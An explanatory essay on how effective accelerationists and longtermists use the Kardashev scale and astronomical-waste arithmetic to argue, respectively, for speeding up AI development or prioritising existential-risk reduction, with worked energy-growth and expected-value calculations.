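# The Kardashev scale and astronomical stakes: how accelerationists and longtermists frame AI's cosmic future

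## The Kardashev scale, longtermism and effective accelerationism

The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by the power they command. A Type I civilization commands about a planet's worth of power, a Type II civilization a star's worth and a Type III civilization a galaxy's worth. The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the scale in 1964 to help astronomers look for signals from other civilizations. More recently, a political movement called effective accelerationism (e/acc) has adopted climbing the scale as a goal. Its supporters want technology, markets and AI to advance as fast as possible so that civilization and intelligence grow, and they use the scale to measure that growth.

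Longtermists also envision a future in space, but most of them draw a very different conclusion about AI. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or, in its strong version, the top one. If civilization could spread through the galaxy, an enormous number of people might live, and losing that future would be worse than almost any other loss. Many longtermists therefore want AI companies to move carefully. Accelerationists call such people "doomers" and "decels". Yet both camps justify what they want done this decade by what civilization might become over millions of years.

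### A scale for finding aliens

Kardashev set out his three types in a paper called "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations". He started from a practical problem, as Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, explains: how powerful would a radio signal from another civilization have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to detect it? The answer was far more powerful than anything humanity could send. So Kardashev sorted civilizations by how much energy they had to spend:

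- Type I has a technological level close to Earth's in 1964 and uses about 4 × 10¹² watts.
- Type II harnesses the output of its own star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Kardashev's example was a civilization that had built a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of energy collectors around a star, which the physicist Freeman Dyson had described in 1960.
- Type III has energy on the scale of its own galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

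In this scheme, Type II and III civilizations broadcast, while Type I civilizations, including humanity, listen. A Type II civilization could transmit large amounts of information in every direction across the galaxy, which humanity could not have done in 1964 even if it had spent all its energy on the task.

The scale was thus a guide to what a telescope might find. Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, complains that later use has obscured this, and says Kardashev never offered the types as a deep theory of what intelligence is or does. Kardashev called his estimates "of no more than a tentative nature". As Ćirković spells out, the scale does assume that growing energy use is typical of civilizations everywhere. But this is a guess about what civilizations tend to do, and it doesn't imply that they ought to do it.

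Astronomers still use the scale for its original purpose. A civilization that captured most of its galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy as heat, so the galaxy would glow in the infrared. In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues looked for that glow in about 100,000 galaxies and found no sign of a civilization reprocessing more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight.

### Sagan's formula and humanity's score

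Kardashev's types lie very far apart. Type II has a hundred trillion times the power of Type I, and the scale has no marks in between. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested finer steps. He put Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, Type 1.1 at 10¹⁷, Type 1.2 at 10¹⁸, and so on. Later writers turned these steps into a formula, which *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) gives in an equivalent form:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

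Here P is a civilization's power in watts and K is its place on the scale. Each tenfold increase in power adds 0.1 to K, so moving up one type requires a ten-billion-fold increase. Type II falls at 10²⁶ watts and Type III at 10³⁶, both below Kardashev's figures.

Humanity's Kardashev rating can be calculated from the energy it uses in a year. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). Dividing that by the about 31.6 million seconds in a year gives 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) has a somewhat higher total, 655 exajoules according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026), or 2.1 × 10¹³ watts. The difference hardly matters because the scale is logarithmic. For 2 × 10¹³ watts, the logarithm is 13.3, subtracting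 6 leaves 7.3, and dividing by 10 gives K ≈ 0.73.

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, only one five-hundredth of the power Sagan's Type I requires, even though its K value makes it sound almost three quarters of the way there. *Waste Heat and Habitability* puts world energy consumption around 1800 at roughly 6,000 terawatt-hours a year, which works out at K ≈ 0.58. Energy use has risen thirtyfold over the industrial era, but this has raised K by only about 0.15.

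By Kardashev's own definition, humanity is already past Type I. His threshold was 4 × 10¹² watts, and the world now uses about five times that. Nielsen finds it odd that so many commentators describe Earth as short of Type I when Kardashev modelled the category on Earth. The confusion comes from Sagan, whose threshold of 10¹⁶ watts is 2,500 times higher. Sagan's threshold doesn't mark a natural boundary. It is about a seventeenth of the sunlight that reaches Earth (1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts by Ćirković's figures), although people often describe Type I as using all of that sunlight. Anyone who talks about reaching Type I must mean Sagan's threshold or something like it, because humanity has already passed Kardashev's.

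### How long the climb would take

If energy use grows at a steady rate g, the time to get from today's power to some target is

t = ln(P_target / P_today) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Start from 2 × 10¹³ watts and let g be 2 per cent a year. Type I needs 500 times today's power. The natural logarithm of 500 is about 6.2, and dividing by 0.02 gives roughly 310 years. Type II needs five trillion times today's power, and the same sum gives about 1,460 years. (Compounding once a year instead of continuously adds 3 years to the first answer and 15 to the second.) At 2 per cent, energy use doubles every 35 years, so Type I is nine doublings away.

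| | Kardashev's figure | Sagan's version | Time from today at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 4 × 10¹² W | 10¹⁶ W | about 310 years |
| Type II | 4 × 10²⁶ W | 10²⁶ W | about 1,460 years |
| Type III | 4 × 10³⁷ W | 10³⁶ W | about 2,610 years on paper; too fast for light |

*Waste Heat and Habitability* uses 2 per cent a year as the average growth in energy use for the industrial era, but the rise from its own figure for 1800 to today's level works out at only about 1.5 per cent a year. The Energy Institute reports that demand grew sixfold over the past 75 years, or about 2.4 per cent a year. Recent growth has been slower. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* puts growth in energy demand at 2 per cent in 2024 and 1.3 per cent in 2025, and Burger (2026), in *Global energy demand up 1.3% in 2025, electricity demand up by 3%*, gives the agency's average for the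 preceding decade as 1.4 per cent. At 1.4 per cent a year, reaching Type I would take about 440 years and Type II about 2,090 years.

So 2 per cent is a little high, and the answer is sensitive to the growth rate. Kardashev assumed 1 per cent, which put his Type II 3,200 years away and his Type III 5,800. None of these dates is a forecast, since there is no reason to think one growth rate will hold for a thousand years. Accelerationists would add that AI is supposed to raise the rate, but it had not visibly done so by 2025. Although data centres' electricity demand grew 17 per cent that year, the IEA says they still accounted for a small share of the growth in world electricity demand.

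Type III, unlike the earlier stages, conflicts with a physical limit, the speed of light. At 2 per cent annual growth, a civilization would need a galaxy's worth of power in about 2,600 years, but the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. Even if ships left today at the speed of light, which no ship can reach, they would by then have reached only the stars within 2,600 light-years, a circle covering about a quarter of one per cent of the galaxy's disc. The region a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and closer to the square once it has filled the thickness of the disc, while steady percentage growth is exponential and eventually outpaces both. A civilization that lives on starlight therefore cannot sustain 2 per cent growth all the way from Type II to Type III.

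A civilization could still spread across the galaxy slowly. At a tenth of the speed of light, crossing it takes about a million years. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of between 50 million and a billion years for a civilization to explore the whole disc at speeds well below that of light. These are long times for a political movement to consider, but they are much shorter than the galaxy's age of around 13 billion years.

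Ćirković projects that humanity's energy use will reach Type I very soon by astronomical standards, "barring a global catastrophe". He wrote that while affiliated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which did as much as any institution to develop longtermism. Longtermists are mostly interested in whether humanity avoids such a catastrophe.

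### Longtermism

Longtermism grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, both philosophers at Oxford, founded the Centre for Effective Altruism there in 2012 and coined the word "longtermism" around 2017, but the idea is older. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated how many lives the reachable universe could support and concluded that making sure civilization survives matters far more than speeding its progress. He used "astronomical waste" to mean the good lives lost for each year that settlement of the universe is delayed. The broader term "astronomical stakes" refers to the total value of the cosmic future, which could be won or lost. Nick Beckstead developed the philosophical case at length in his 2013 doctoral thesis, and Hilary Greaves and MacAskill gave the strong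 version its standard statement in "The Case for Strong Longtermism", first circulated in 2019. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) then brought the ideas to general readers.

The central concept in most of this work is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Under this definition, a world where billions of people live comfortably under a permanent tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe, because of the potential lost. The argument for reducing existential risk does not require space travel, since Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for future people to outnumber the present population many times over. But the largest population estimates assume that people settle other stars, and with those numbers even a tiny reduction in the risk of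 extinction can look worth more than anything else a person might do. Longtermists care about a star's energy output only as a means of supporting these future lives.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022, when an anonymous account called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced it to its followers. Four pseudonymous authors published a newsletter on the idea the same month. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts these events and includes Jezos's admission that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". The name is a dig at effective altruism and a reference to accelerationism, an older school of thought around the British philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism as a force that transforms society whether or not anyone steers it. In a March 2023 Twitter conversation transcribed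 by diyhpl.us (2023), Beff recalled meeting another e/acc founder, known as bayeslord, online, where they talked about the meaning of life and bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety".

The movement's main statement of principles is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord published on 10 July 2022. They argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours forms of matter that are better at capturing free energy, meaning energy that can still do work. They say civilization should follow this tendency by looking for new resources beyond the solar system, where most free energy is. The *Notes* do not mention Kardashev, but the argument clearly fits his scale, and Beff has elsewhere described the movement's aim as climbing the "Kardashev gradient".

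In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) describes as a former Google quantum computing engineer. By then e/acc had powerful supporters. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had both put "e/acc" in their online profiles. Many journalists read Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 as a statement of the same beliefs.

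The quarrel with effective altruism reached a wide public a month later, when OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week. According to Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the press cast the affair as a fight between altruists who wanted to slow the development of artificial general intelligence and accelerationists who wanted to speed it up. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days before Altman returned, said in an interview quoted in Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) that the two camps were "mostly the same people" and differed only over whether it would be a problem if humanity got wiped out.

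Shear's line is a good one, but not quite fair. Many of e/acc's supporters did not work on AI, and according to The New Atlantis they joined out of frustration with a tech industry that seemed to have grown timid. Both founders have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. But Shear's line had some basis. In the *Notes*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and they expect intelligence to leave that substrate behind to reach the stars.

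## The accelerationist case for climbing the Kardashev scale

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord approach AI through physics and economics. They argue that living things, minds and markets all adapt to capture more free energy, that open competition drives this adaptation better than any central authority could, and that people should therefore speed it up. The *Notes* is a loose list of points and leaves out some steps of the argument.

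### From heat to markets

The list starts with dissipative adaptation, a theory of the physicist Jeremy England. It holds, roughly, that matter with a steady outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb the energy and release it as heat. Verdon and bayeslord infer that futures in which matter captures more free energy are exponentially more likely than others. Living things are good at absorbing energy and releasing it as heat. Verdon told the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023 that people produce heat far more efficiently than a rock of similar mass (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Living things also copy themselves, and the copies burn still more free energy, so the two founders treat evolution as a special case of England's principle.

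The founders see intelligence as the same adaptation on a shorter timescale. Evolution needs many generations to fit a species to its surroundings, while an animal that recognizes patterns can find a new source of food in an afternoon. People form larger units, such as companies and states, which the founders call "meta-organisms". These compete for resources, and a market moves money and labour towards the ones that use them well. The founders therefore consider capitalism a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Nick Land. They conclude that people should help this process along, because it produced everything we value and has much further to go.

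The argument is weakest where it moves from what physics makes likely to what people ought to do. Verdon and bayeslord justify this step with a phrase about following the "will of the universe". A reader can reject it and still accept the economic case for competition over central control, which doesn't depend on England's theory and matters more for AI policy.

### Why variety matters

For this part of the argument, the *Notes* rely on a theorem that the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A simple version is easy to derive. Suppose a population contains several types, where type i makes up a share xᵢ of the total and grows at a fixed rate fᵢ. The average growth rate is f̄ = Σ xᵢfᵢ. Types that grow faster than average gain share:

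dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Putting this into the formula for the average gives

df̄/dt = Σ xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)² = Var(f)

So the average improves at a rate equal to the variance, a measure of how widely the types differ. In an industry where half the output comes from firms growing at 2 per cent a year and half from firms growing at 4 per cent, average growth is 3 per cent and rises by 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster firms gain share. If the two halves grow at 0 and 6 per cent, average growth is still 3 per cent but rises nine times as fast. If every firm grows at the same rate, the average does not rise.

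Selection also reduces variety, because the winners crowd out the rest, so a system needs a constant supply of new experiments to keep improving. This is why e/acc supporters care so much about start-ups, open-source software and free speech. In a side note, Verdon and bayeslord extend the idea to government, imagining an archipelago of "network states" with different systems of rule that compete for members and capital.

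A central authority, they argue, can't match this. It sees only part of what is going on, and its information degrades on the way up the hierarchy. It relies on simple models of a chaotic system, in which small errors grow quickly. Even total surveillance wouldn't fix this, since officials would still have to reduce everything to terms a human can follow. And whoever corrupts the few people at the top controls the whole structure. In his conversation with Fridman, Verdon compared decentralized control to quantum error correction, where engineers spread information across many parts of a computer so that damage to one part doesn't destroy the information. His example of bad design was OpenAI, which a few board members had nearly brought down the month before.

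When a new technology appears, the founders want the free market to determine what it is good for. They think heavy regulation slows the discovery of anything better because it makes everyone do much the same thing.

### Where the Kardashev scale comes in

Another e/acc newsletter post, "What the F* is e/acc", which Fridman read out to Verdon, sets four goals that depend on one another. The first is to increase the energy humanity can harness and so "climb the Kardashev gradient", which in the short term almost certainly means nuclear fission. The others are population and economic growth, artificial general intelligence, and transport between planets and stars.

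Verdon explained the scale to Fridman using the popular definition of Type I, power use equal to all the sunlight that falls on Earth. That level is K ≈ 1.12 on Sagan's formula. If energy use grew 2 per cent a year, humanity would reach it in about 450 years, compared with 310 for K = 1.

Verdon's main reason for climbing the Kardashev scale is survival. He thinks life and consciousness are rare and precious, and that a civilization that stops growing will eventually die. He also told Fridman that humanity has a responsibility to the future people whom a larger civilization could support, an argument a longtermist could also make. He expects the benefits of climbing the scale to be too large for anyone now alive to imagine.

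By 2026 Verdon was also arguing that energy is a better measure of progress than happiness. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for the Manifold podcast, he said that many effective altruists want to maximize pleasure and minimize suffering, and that this leads to slot machines, drugs and endless short videos. He would rather measure survival directly, because pleasure and pain evolved as rough signals of whether a creature is likely to survive. Physicists can define free energy (in the simplest case F = U − TS, total energy minus temperature times entropy), and he describes the Kardashev scale as a count of how much of it a civilization captures.

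He advised a worried young scientist to find the work that would do most to move civilization up the scale. He said he had left a secure career in quantum computing for this reason, and he founded the company Extropic to build more energy-efficient AI chips.

The Kardashev scale measures only power use, so it would not register the efficiency gains that Verdon's company, Extropic, is pursuing. Verdon told Hsu's co-interviewers that the ultimate good is civilization's total intelligence, which he calculates by multiplying its power in watts by the intelligence it obtains per watt. Extropic aims to increase intelligence per watt ten-thousandfold. If it succeeded, civilization would gain as much intelligence as it would from a rise of 0.4 on the scale, but K would not change. So for Verdon too, energy seems to be more a means than an end, although he often speaks as if capturing it were the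 point.

### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen starts from human welfare, arguing in the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that technology and free markets have made people richer and healthier and will keep doing so if nobody stops them. VentureBeat described the manifesto as a full-throated defence of technology and capitalism as the answer to most of the world's problems. One of the manifesto's central claims is that "everything good is downstream of growth". The artist Ben Grosser left those words visible in a version that blacks out most of the text (Andreessen and Grosser, 2023).

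The manifesto is almost as ambitious as Verdon's programme. Jones (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Andreessen believes Earth could hold 50 billion people, with far more once humanity settles other planets. He wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. Even without the first step, a thousandfold increase in today's world total would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, or K ≈ 1.03, just past Sagan's Type I. He names Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism and shares their view of central planning, but he takes it from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and no planner can gather it.

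But Andreessen defends growth for its benefits to people. He argues that slowing AI would cause deaths, because AI could cure diseases and prevent accidents, and he calls these deaths a form of murder. He and his business partner also discussed quality of life and help for marginalized communities in their firm's podcast episode on the manifesto, reposted as Horowitz and Andreessen (2026). Meyer (2023) still judged the vision utopian in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

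The difference affects how each argument treats risk. If more energy stopped improving people's lives, Andreessen would lose his reason to want it, but Verdon would not. By the same logic, Andreessen has to count any deaths that AI causes against it, just as he counts the lives it saves in its favour. His case therefore depends partly on the factual question of whether faster AI would save more people than it killed. In Verdon's argument from physics, it matters less who survives, as long as something intelligent does.

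It is often hard to tell which version other supporters hold. Verdon counts Garry Tan and the investor Balaji Srinivasan among those who adopted e/acc, but people can put the label in an online profile without caring about thermodynamics. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, presents it mainly as a cultural movement that could counter dystopian science fiction and bring about a renaissance in the West. Verdon doesn't seem to mind these differences. He described e/acc to Fridman as a very thin framework from which people can make their own "forks", as programmers do when they copy a piece of software and develop it in a new direction.

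The best known of these forks is Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, which stands for "defensive" or "decentralized" acceleration. Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, debated Verdon in March 2026. The summary of a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) describes the d/acc position as "accelerate, but carefully, or risk losing control".

### Verdon's case in 2026

Verdon's slogan in the Manifold interview was "accelerate or die". He said that groups that embrace new technology outcompete groups that don't, so those who slow down fade out. Hsu supported this with a thought experiment in which half the world restrains AI and the other half, which doesn't, soon dominates. Verdon offered a longer-term version with two Earths. People on the Earth that keeps accelerating live very long lives, run many of their computers on a swarm of satellites around the Sun and can deflect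 asteroids. An asteroid eventually wipes out the people on the Earth that stops.

AI is central to Verdon's case because he thinks discoveries depend on how many capable minds are at work. He models breakthroughs as a Poisson process, in which events occur at random but at a steady average rate. If each mind has λ breakthroughs a year on average, N minds working in parallel have Nλ. Many brilliant physicists have worked on nuclear fusion without solving it. Verdon proposes putting far more intelligence on the problem, and AI, unlike physicists, can be copied.

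He also thinks the "doomers" are dangerous because of what he calls hyperstition, a belief that helps to make itself true. He told Hsu that people who dwell on AI disasters start building the things they fear, for instance by training models on cyberattacks to study the danger. The claim has some support, since AI companies founded out of concern for safety did go on to build some of the most powerful models. It is much less convincing as a general rule. Aviation engineers spend their careers thinking about crashes, and flying has become far safer as a result.

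Verdon most fears a large gap in AI capabilities, where one company or government gets so far ahead that it can predict and manipulate everybody else. The worst case would be a world government with a single dominant AI, which he compared to *1984*. He told Hsu he would rather die than let that happen. To prevent it, he wants to spread AI as widely as possible through open-source models and something like a constitutional right to own computing power. He thinks dangerous AI is likely to come from concentrated power, whereas many AI safety researchers worry that it will come from systems nobody can control.

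### Harms that cannot be undone

The argument from variety works best against regulation where mistakes are small and people can recover from them. If a hundred companies try a hundred ways of using AI in accounting, most will fail, their investors will lose some money and everyone else will copy the ones that worked. A regulator who picked one approach in advance would probably pick wrong, and might never find out. For most uses of AI, this is a good reason to presume against detailed rules.

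Verdon told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the damage it causes, and that customers who face liability won't buy unreliable products. Fridman asked him about proposals from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, including independent audits and a rule that a third of AI research budgets go to safety. Verdon called the one-third figure arbitrary and said that auditing firms would emerge without a law, because buyers would want proof that a product works. This approach is reasonable for faulty products, but liability applies only after the harm is done, and a large enough catastrophe would leave no surviving victims to sue and no company able to pay damages.

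The mathematics has the same gap. Fisher's equation tracks each type's share of a population, and the shares always add up to one. If every type's growth rate fell by ten percentage points, the variance would stay the same and the average growth rate would keep improving at the same speed, even while the population shrank towards nothing. The theorem explains how a surviving population gets better, but it can't be used to predict whether the population will survive.

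Variety can even raise the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each laboratory working on some disease independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of finding a cure and a 0.1 per cent chance of accidentally starting a pandemic. With ten laboratories, the yearly chance of a cure is about 10 per cent and the chance of a pandemic about 1 per cent. With a hundred, the chance of a cure rises to 63 per cent, but the chance of a pandemic rises to nearly 10 per cent. A single laboratory's success or accident affects everyone. If a single careless developer could use AI to do permanent damage to the world, then adding developers likewise raises the chances of both benefit and disaster.

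Hsu put a version of this objection to Verdon, suggesting that doomers would happily accept as much variance as possible if the risk of a disaster for humanity were kept as low as possible. Verdon replied that nobody can separate the two, because disruptive innovations also come from the extremes. He argued that a society that cuts off extreme events will become rigid and crack when conditions change.

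He is right that the two are hard to separate, but people do it all the time. His examples in the interview were start-up investing and the stock market, where an investor who buys shares can't lose more than they cost. That limit makes it sensible to back wild ideas. Nuclear fission, the first rung of e/acc's own ladder, is a harder case. Governments permit reactors and restrict bombs, though both use the same physics, and so have kept much of the benefit while limiting the worst use. Accelerationists can fairly reply that the rules for reactors became so heavy that many countries stopped building them. Fission shows that good extremes can be separated from bad ones, but that doing so can sacrifice some of the benefit.

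Verdon refuses to estimate the probability that AI will kill most people because, he says, the world is too chaotic for anyone to calculate it. But if nobody can foresee the effects of a regulation or the odds of a catastrophe, nobody can foresee that acceleration will go well either. He relies instead on the physical tendency of systems to grow, but that would at most describe systems in general, and many particular species and civilizations have died out.

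The accelerationists have a good reply, that control could be permanent too. Hsu argued that if one country restricts AI and Singapore keeps building it, Singapore wins. Effective control therefore requires a world government, and whoever runs it will have power over everyone else. Verdon added that this government would have to police every computer in every basement, and would attract exactly the people who should never run it. Anyone who takes irreversible harm seriously has to count this among the risks. But that leaves two possible disasters to compare, and a general presumption against regulation is no basis for choosing between them.

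Hsu's argument also ignores the options between no rules and a world government. Verdon himself told Fridman in 2023 that the most advanced AI hardware depends on a handful of firms: Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML supplies the machines for making them. He regards this dependence as a weakness and is trying to build an alternative. While it lasts, though, governments could limit the largest AI projects through a few suppliers, without searching people's homes.

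Verdon came close to conceding the main point in the Manifold interview, when he explained why governments perform worse than companies. Badly run companies fail and better ones replace them, he said, but nobody can apply that selection to whole countries, because it "would be devastating for people in that country". The same reasoning applies with more force to humanity as a whole, since no other humanity can take over if this one fails.

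Verdon's position has softened. He told the interviewers that he used to favour pure decentralization and now thinks some balance is important. Because so little information reaches the top of a society, he wants those at the top to send down only a few simple commands, as the US Federal Reserve does when it sets an interest rate. A ban on one especially dangerous capability, or a cap on the size of AI training runs, would be simple enough to qualify. Verdon said that some regulation of AI might be acceptable, but that no current proposal had the right scope and that for now it was best to have none, until people work out how the technology works. Waiting is sensible for most products, since a company can recall a bad one and the rules can follow, but it would be a poor approach to an AI system whose first serious failure was permanent.

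## The longtermist case from astronomical waste

The best-known longtermist argument for caution starts from a complaint that accelerationists share, that usable energy is going to waste all over the universe. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) writes that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms." An advanced civilization could use that energy to support people living good lives.

### Counting the lost lives

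Bostrom's calculation of what delay costs covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs. It has three rough inputs:

- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- With a planet-sized computer at each star, a civilization could get about 10⁴² operations per second from it.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer.

Multiplying the first two gives 10⁵⁵ operations per second, and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated human minds running at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

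Some readers will doubt that a simulated mind could be a person, so Bostrom repeats the calculation for biological humans. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and the loss is over 10¹³ lives per second, more than a thousand times the Earth's present population. Bostrom thinks both figures are cautious. He sets aside Ćirković's estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century because it assumes that a civilization could use all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

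A civilization that used all this starlight would be beyond the top of Kardashev's scale. If the supercluster's stars were all like the Sun, they would give off about 4 × 10³⁹ watts, a hundred times his figure for Type III.

### Why safety beats speed

On these numbers, bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. Bostrom admits that this looks like a utilitarian argument for developing technology as fast as possible. A reader who saw only the first half of the paper could mistake him for an early accelerationist.

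But humanity might also fail to settle space at all, and then it would lose the whole future instead of a small part of it. Suppose the settled future would last T years, with the same value v in each year, and that humanity has a probability p of reaching it. The expected value is pvT. A delay of d years costs pvd, while raising the probability of success by Δ gains ΔvT. The two are equal when

d = ΔT / p

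If the future lasts a billion years, p is close to 1 and existential risk falls by one percentage point (Δ = 0.01), then d is 10 million years. Bostrom puts it at "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years. The same reduction is worth more delay if humanity's chances are worse. With p at 0.5, it is worth 20 million years.

The value of each year, v, no longer appears in the formula. The choice between speed and safety therefore depends on the future being extremely long compared with any delay that people now alive could cause, and it is the same whether delay loses ten lives per second or 10²⁹. The huge population figures matter only for comparing protection of the future with other causes, such as preventing malaria.

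By the same formula, bringing settlement forward by a year is worthwhile only if it raises existential risk by less than about one in a billion. Nobody can estimate the risks of AI nearly that precisely, so in practice someone who accepts the argument can ignore the losses from delay and consider only whether a policy makes catastrophe more or less likely.

The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the effective altruists' online reference work, reaches a similar result with a different argument, which it credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so one wouldn't expect burning stars and expanding space to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its potential value per year. A decade's delay would then lose a billionth of that value. A 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade would reduce the expected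 value by a thousandth, a million times as much.

None of this shows that slower AI development is safer. If a delay made catastrophe more likely, for instance by leaving humanity exposed for longer to a danger that AI could remove, the same arithmetic would be an equally strong reason to move faster.

### What the argument assumes

Bostrom addresses his conclusion to "standard utilitarians", for whom reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He thinks many other people should accept it too, including those who value friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness. They need only agree that value adds up across lives, so that a good life counts for no less because billions of others exist. Someone who thinks that variety matters, and that each additional life adds less of it, could still accept the conclusion if a large part of what they value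 adds up across lives.

He also assumes that future lives would be worth living. He considers this a weak assumption, because a civilization able to settle a supercluster could surely provide decent conditions. But a civilization with the means to give everyone a good life may not choose to do so, as rich societies have often shown.

The arithmetic depends most on the assumption that a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it. Suppose value loses a fraction r of its weight each year. A delay of d years then loses about rd of the total, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 0.01/r years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, that is one year, compared with 10 million without discounting. Bostrom says his conclusion can survive some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, concede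 that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. They reply that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting people's welfare merely because it comes later. Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent of economists with expertise in the subject favoured a rate of zero.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on counting people who may never exist. He notes that someone who counts only existing people would care more about speed, because those people can benefit from new technology only if it arrives before they die.

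### Maxipok

A decade later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) turned the conclusion into a rule called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and says that other moral ends exist. Some longtermists have since criticized it for treating all OK outcomes alike.

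Maxipok differs from the better-known rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. No action can eliminate the risk of extinction, so the worst case is always that everyone is about to die. Bostrom points out that, under the worst-case rule, everyone should therefore start partying.

Maxipok also does not justify stopping technology for good. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never develops most of the technology it could have had. One of his examples is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change, which is close to what Verdon fears. A third kind of catastrophe is a technologically advanced future with little of value in it, such as one where machines without consciousness replace people. In a fourth, humanity reaches a good and technologically mature state but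 later ruins it. Bostrom disagrees with accelerationists about timing and order. He wants humanity to develop mature technology eventually, and describes a delay of several million years as "brief" if it helps humanity get there safely.

His lowest estimate of what is at stake leaves out space settlement. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ people in total. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as rescuing a million people today. His estimate for minds running on computers across the reachable universe is 10⁵² lives. If that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save 10³⁰ lives in expectation. The paper gives 10²⁰,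 apparently by mistake. With numbers this large, an error of a factor of ten billion makes no difference to the conclusion, which is one reason to be wary of such calculations.

### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill wanted an argument that depended less on utilitarianism and on settling space. As a claim about value, their strong longtermism concerns the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend charitable money or which career to choose. In those decisions, they say, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which begins about 100 years from now, and does much more good then than in the near future. They judge options by their expected benefits, given what people know when they choose.

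For comparison, they use malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate how many lives $100 would save if spent on reducing different risks, under three assumptions about the expected number of future lives. Their main estimate of future lives is 10²⁴. They get the lowest, 10¹⁴, by assuming that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives per century and no digital minds.

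| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

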